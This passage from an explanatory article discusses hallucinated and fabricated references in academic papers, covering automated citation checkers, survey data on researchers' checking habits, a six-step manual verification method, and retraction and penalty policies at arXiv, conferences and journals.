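The combination costs more, though not every reference needs a model. In CiteTracer, the checker built by Li and colleagues, fixed rules settled 62% of the references and stored results or similar shortcuts another 4%. The remaining 35% went to language models. The system handled about one reference every two seconds, so a list of 40 would take about 80 seconds.

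When a tool flags a real reference as fabricated, an editor has to spend time looking for the work or asking the author for a copy. If nobody looks, an honest author can lose a publication. When a tool misses a fabricated reference, readers can't trace the evidence for the claim, and other authors may copy the reference before anyone corrects it.

Whether catching more fabricated references is worth the extra false flags depends partly on how common fabrications are. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, RefChecker caught 14 more problematic references than HalluCiteChecker and raised 16 more false flags, which most editors would consider worthwhile. But if only 1% of references were problematic and both checkers' error rates stayed the same, RefChecker would raise about 53 extra false flags for each extra problematic reference it caught. An editor might accept that for a few suspicious papers,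 but probably not for every submission to a large conference.

A checker can also reduce the harm from false flags by separating references that contradict the record from those it can't confirm or rule out. CiteTracer labels the second kind "potential". Examples include a reference that gives an author's nickname instead of their full first name, or a volume number that no index lists. Li and colleagues included 271 such references in their test, and GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated, although the papers were real. Li and colleagues still advise editors to check every flagged reference by hand before acting on it, and not to treat a faulty reference as proof of misconduct.

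## Checking a reference list before submission or publication

Automated checkers make enough mistakes that a person has to look at whatever they flag, but many authors and reviewers hardly check references at all. In the third part of the GhostCite study, Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their habits, posting a questionnaire on social media and emailing it to 300 randomly chosen authors and program committee members from the eight conferences. Of the 97 people who answered, the team excluded three who claimed both to paste in reference entries unchecked "often" and to verify every field meticulously.

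Of the remaining 94 people, 39 (41.5%) said they had at some point copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it. Of those 39, 26 chose "rarely" and 13 (13.8% of the 94) said they did it often.

Reviewers do little to make up for this. Of the 30 people who answered the questions for reviewers, only seven said they check the reference section carefully, while 18 said they skim it and five said they ignore it. That means 23 (76.7%) do not check thoroughly. Only two frequently click on a DOI in a submission to see whether the paper exists. With so few answers, the margin of error on the 76.7% would be about 15 percentage points either way, even for a random sample.

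Of the 94 respondents, 86 (91.5%) said authors are mainly responsible for verifying references, and only three said reviewers are. Xu and colleagues worry that this view takes pressure off conferences and publishers. Still, 66 respondents (70.2%) said conferences should "absolutely" run automated checks on submissions, while 25 said "maybe" and three said no.

These answers are self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Of the 75 respondents who use AI tools, 65 (86.7%) said they look up a reference from such a tool even when it looks perfect. Xu and colleagues suspect exaggeration, because so many respondents also admitted to pasting in entries without checking them. Both answers could be true, though, since one question was about AI suggestions and the other about entries from the internet. The respondents were also a mixed group of volunteers,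 14 of whom had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than those who did not, but their survey did not measure this. None of its 40 questions was about how many invalid citations a person had published, and the team did not collect names, so it could not check respondents' papers. Only 11 respondents said they did not use AI tools, so the comparison would have been weak even with that data.

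### The check in six steps

The GhostCite reviewers only had to establish whether a flagged work existed and matched the reference. An author or editor needs to go further, because, as Tay points out, a match in a database cannot show that a paper supports the sentence that cites it. A full check has six steps:

1. **Resolve the identifier.** Look up the DOI or PubMed number and see which work comes up. If it leads nowhere or to a different work, something in the reference is wrong. A missing identifier means little, because many books, older articles and conference papers have none.
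2. **Search for the exact title in two indexes.** Google Scholar is a good first choice because it is so broad. Add an index that keeps its own records, such as DBLP for computer science or PubMed for medicine. Ignore Google Scholar's "[CITATION]" stubs. If nothing matches, try the first author's surname with a few distinctive words from the title, then the journal's or conference's own table of contents.
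3. **Compare the authors, year and venue.** Check the whole author list, since models often name the right first author and invent the rest. A preprint and its published version can have different years.
4. **Open the work.** Compare its first page with the reference, because indexes contain mistakes too.
5. **Confirm that it supports the claim.** Find the passage or result that the citing sentence relies on.
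6. **Record the result.** Note the date, the indexes searched, a link to the work and any correction made, so that a coauthor or editor doesn't have to start again.

Xu and colleagues advise researchers to read at least the abstract of anything they cite. The abstract is enough to show that the work exists and is on the right subject, but a specific number or finding may appear only in the full text. When asked whether they verify that a cited paper contains the claim, 48 of the 84 respondents who answered said they always do. Yet 38 of 84 said they would cite a paper based on its title or abstract if they could not get the full text.

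At three minutes per reference, a list of 40 takes two hours to check. Software can shorten the early steps. Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools, and ran them through a free checker called Scholar Sidekick. It matched 93 with high confidence, though 14 of those had small errors, mostly in the year or the venue. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up and found that all seven were real. Some had no DOI or had appeared under a different title in another version. In one case, the title "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen". The program reduced 100 searches to seven, but someone would still have to open all 100 works to check the claims they were cited for.

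### Three references worked through

The first example is a correct reference to "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", by Hendrycks and colleagues, from ICLR 2020. ICLR papers usually have no DOI, so the check starts with the title, which Google Scholar and DBLP both list. The authors, year and conference match, and the paper is free to read on OpenReview. The reference passes if the manuscript cites it as evidence that a data processing method can make a model more robust. But if the manuscript cites it for a claim about training costs, someone has to find that claim in the paper first.

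A single search is not enough to catch an error like the wrong AugMix title that 16 conference papers copied. A hurried checker could think the title is right because it has many citations in Google Scholar, and OpenReview's citation button would seem to confirm it. The mistake becomes obvious only when someone opens the paper and reads its first page.

Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" is an erroneous citation. An exact search for the title finds nothing, but the reference also gives two authors, a conference (IJCAI 2019) and page numbers. Searching for the authors' names or looking in the proceedings leads to the real paper. The citing author should correct the title and then check the claim as usual.

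The third example is "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from OSDI 2021. The reference lists no DOI or authors, so there is little to search for except the title, and neither Google Scholar nor DBLP has it. The GhostCite reviewers went through the complete OSDI proceedings and found no such paper. The manuscript's author should delete the reference and either find another source for the claim or drop it. The author should not replace it with the real paper whose title is closest without reading that paper first.

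The record for these three references might look like this, assuming that the two real papers support the claims:

| Reference | Exact title search | Other details | Work opened | Claim supported | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ICLR 2020 | Found in both indexes | All match | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Kenny and Keane, IJCAI 2019 | Not found; real title found through the authors and conference | All match | Yes | Yes | Correct the title |
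| Heimdallr, OSDI 2021 | Not found in either index or the proceedings | No authors given | No | Impossible to check | Delete |

### What an unresolved reference proves

If every search fails, the reference is unresolved. How strongly this suggests that the work does not exist depends on where someone looked. The evidence that Heimdallr does not exist is very strong because a conference's proceedings are a complete list of its papers. The evidence is weaker for the 2023 journal article credited to Alex Brown and James Wilson, because Xu and colleagues report only failed database searches. It would be stronger if someone also checked the journal's issues for that year and did not find the article. For a thesis or an internal report, a failed search may mean very little.

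A search can also miss a real work because someone has shortened or reworded its title. Topaz and colleagues cite the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real title is almost twice as long and spells out "intellectual disabilities", so they class the reference as a probable error rather than a fabrication. About half of the references that CiteVerifier flagged in conference papers were real academic works.

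Even proof that a cited work does not exist would not show who or what invented the reference, or whether the author meant to deceive. An editor should therefore ask the author for a copy, or at least ask where the reference came from.

Authors checking their own manuscripts don't have to settle any of this. If they cannot find a work they cite, they should remove the reference, because their readers probably can't find it either.

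### Why checking a few references is not enough

Suppose a list of 40 references contains two fabricated ones, and an editor checks five at random. The chance that all five are real is

(38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36) ≈ 0.76

so the editor misses both fabrications 76% of the time. For an even chance of catching at least one, the editor would have to check 12 references, and for a 95% chance, 31. If only one reference is fabricated, as in most of the affected papers in the GhostCite study, checking five misses it 87.5% of the time.

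Focusing on the riskiest references helps, but less than one might expect. An editor could start with recent works on obscure topics, which models are especially likely to invent. If that narrowed the list to 20 references, including both fabrications, checking five at random would still miss both 55% of the time.

Random checks work much better when most of the references are invented. If ten of 15 are invented, checking three will miss them all only about 2% of the time. A journal that has time for only a few checks per manuscript will therefore usually catch the worst cases but miss most of the ordinary ones. If a quick check finds an invented reference, the editor should check the whole list.

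### A retraction caused by formatting

An author can choose real papers and still end up with invented references. On 6 July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the aging brain that it had published nine months earlier. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the results before submitting. Most of the dozen or more references could not be found in public databases. The references were not the only reason for the retraction, because the authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to make a figure.

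A PubMed number is arbitrary, so an article's title and authors can't be worked out from it. Unless the program looks up the number, a model can only guess these details, and the text of the manuscript helps it guess something plausible. PubMed itself can supply a formatted reference for any article it lists, and reference managers such as Zotero can import the details from the number. Both copy an existing record, so they may reproduce its mistakes but will not make up a paper.

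Formatting looks like a clerical job, so authors may not think to check it. In the GhostCite survey, 23 people said they use AI tools to format references, as many as use them to find papers, but only six use them to verify that a paper exists. The nonexistent reference in Topaz's manuscript appeared while a chatbot was polishing the text. It is therefore safest to check a reference list after the last edit, because earlier edits may have introduced errors.

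### What arXiv, conferences and journals do

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that the repository would suspend authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples included hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the suspension, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference would have to accept a paper before the author could post it on arXiv.

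arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv requires prior peer review only in some cases. Typically, it lifts that condition after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect submissions with a detection program and through complaints from readers. It usually holds all coauthors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed, but it would not suspend the thousands of members of a large physics collaboration because of one person. Sigurðsson presents all this as enforcement of existing policy, under which authors already answered for incorrect references however they had produced them.

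AI conferences have similar policies. NeurIPS (2026) says in its handbook that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct, and that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, including the references. For its 2026 conference, ICLR rejected submissions that contained hallucinated references without completing their review. It used detection software only to select papers for closer inspection, and required one of the researchers overseeing the reviews to find concrete evidence before it acted. Reviewers whose reports contained hallucinated references could also have their own submissions rejected.

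The organizers of ACL 2026 went further and rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. According to ACL, software flagged possible problems in the final versions, and senior organizers then confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The rule applied whether a person or a model had written the reference. Authors who wanted to resubmit had to go through the normal process.

*追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026) is an interview with Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*. Kleinert said automated screening of new submissions flags references that it cannot verify in existing databases, and editors make further checks later. If they find inappropriate hallucinated citations, they reject the manuscript, even late in the process, and tell the authors why. Where the problem is widespread, they may also contact the authors' institution and recommend better training. Kleinert cautioned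 that current tools cannot reliably recognize the most realistic invented references.

李 and 梅 report that *Science*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* told the news site STAT that they use tools to verify references, while the publisher PLOS was still looking for a suitable tool.

### The case against harsh penalties

Dietterich defends arXiv's rule by saying that if authors did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That conclusion is fair for a manuscript full of invented references or one with a chatbot's remarks left in the text, but it is much less convincing when an author checks the list and misses one bad reference, as Topaz did. In an interview reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), Topaz recalled being "deeply embarrassed" and said the experience led to the *Lancet* audit. A one-year ban would have been a harsh response to a mistake that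 an editor's query could fix.

arXiv's standard of proof also has a gap. A reference to a nonexistent work is good evidence that the authors never opened it, but it is not incontrovertible evidence that a model wrote it. ACL avoids the problem by ignoring where a reference came from. But under its rule, someone who copied one nonexistent reference from a colleague faces the same penalty as someone who let a chatbot invent ten.

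False flags are a more practical objection. Even in the *Lancet* audit, about one flag in 11 was probably wrong. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If one in 1,000 of those led to a false accusation that nobody caught, about 30 groups of authors a month could lose access to the main repository in their field. This is why it matters that people confirm each case and that authors can reply before a penalty takes effect.

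Coauthors can also suffer for another author's mistake. In December 2025 a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of its references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was a professor there. According to 李 and 梅, the university said that the professor had stepped down as an associate dean and that the student would face its disciplinary process.

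The GhostCite survey suggests that researchers prefer penalties that depend on the number of errors. Of the 94 respondents, 56 would immediately reject a paper under review if they found several incorrect or fake references, and 38 would ask for an explanation. For a single mistake, such as a wrong year, 61 would only mention it in their minor comments and four would reject the paper. The team did not ask about a single fabricated reference, which is the hardest and most common case.

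The arXiv ban is severe, but it may not deter many people if staff rarely apply it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references may reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and hear any appeal. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin nonetheless welcomes the ban, because she expects it to affect mainly paper mills and because authors can appeal.

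Opinions differ just as much about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat the fabrication as misconduct. Topaz and colleagues recommend a correction or retraction when the fabricated references affect a paper's conclusions. Their proposal is fairer to authors who made one minor mistake, but editors would have to judge how much each reference matters. Inaction was a far more common problem than excessive punishment at the time of the audit, when journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.
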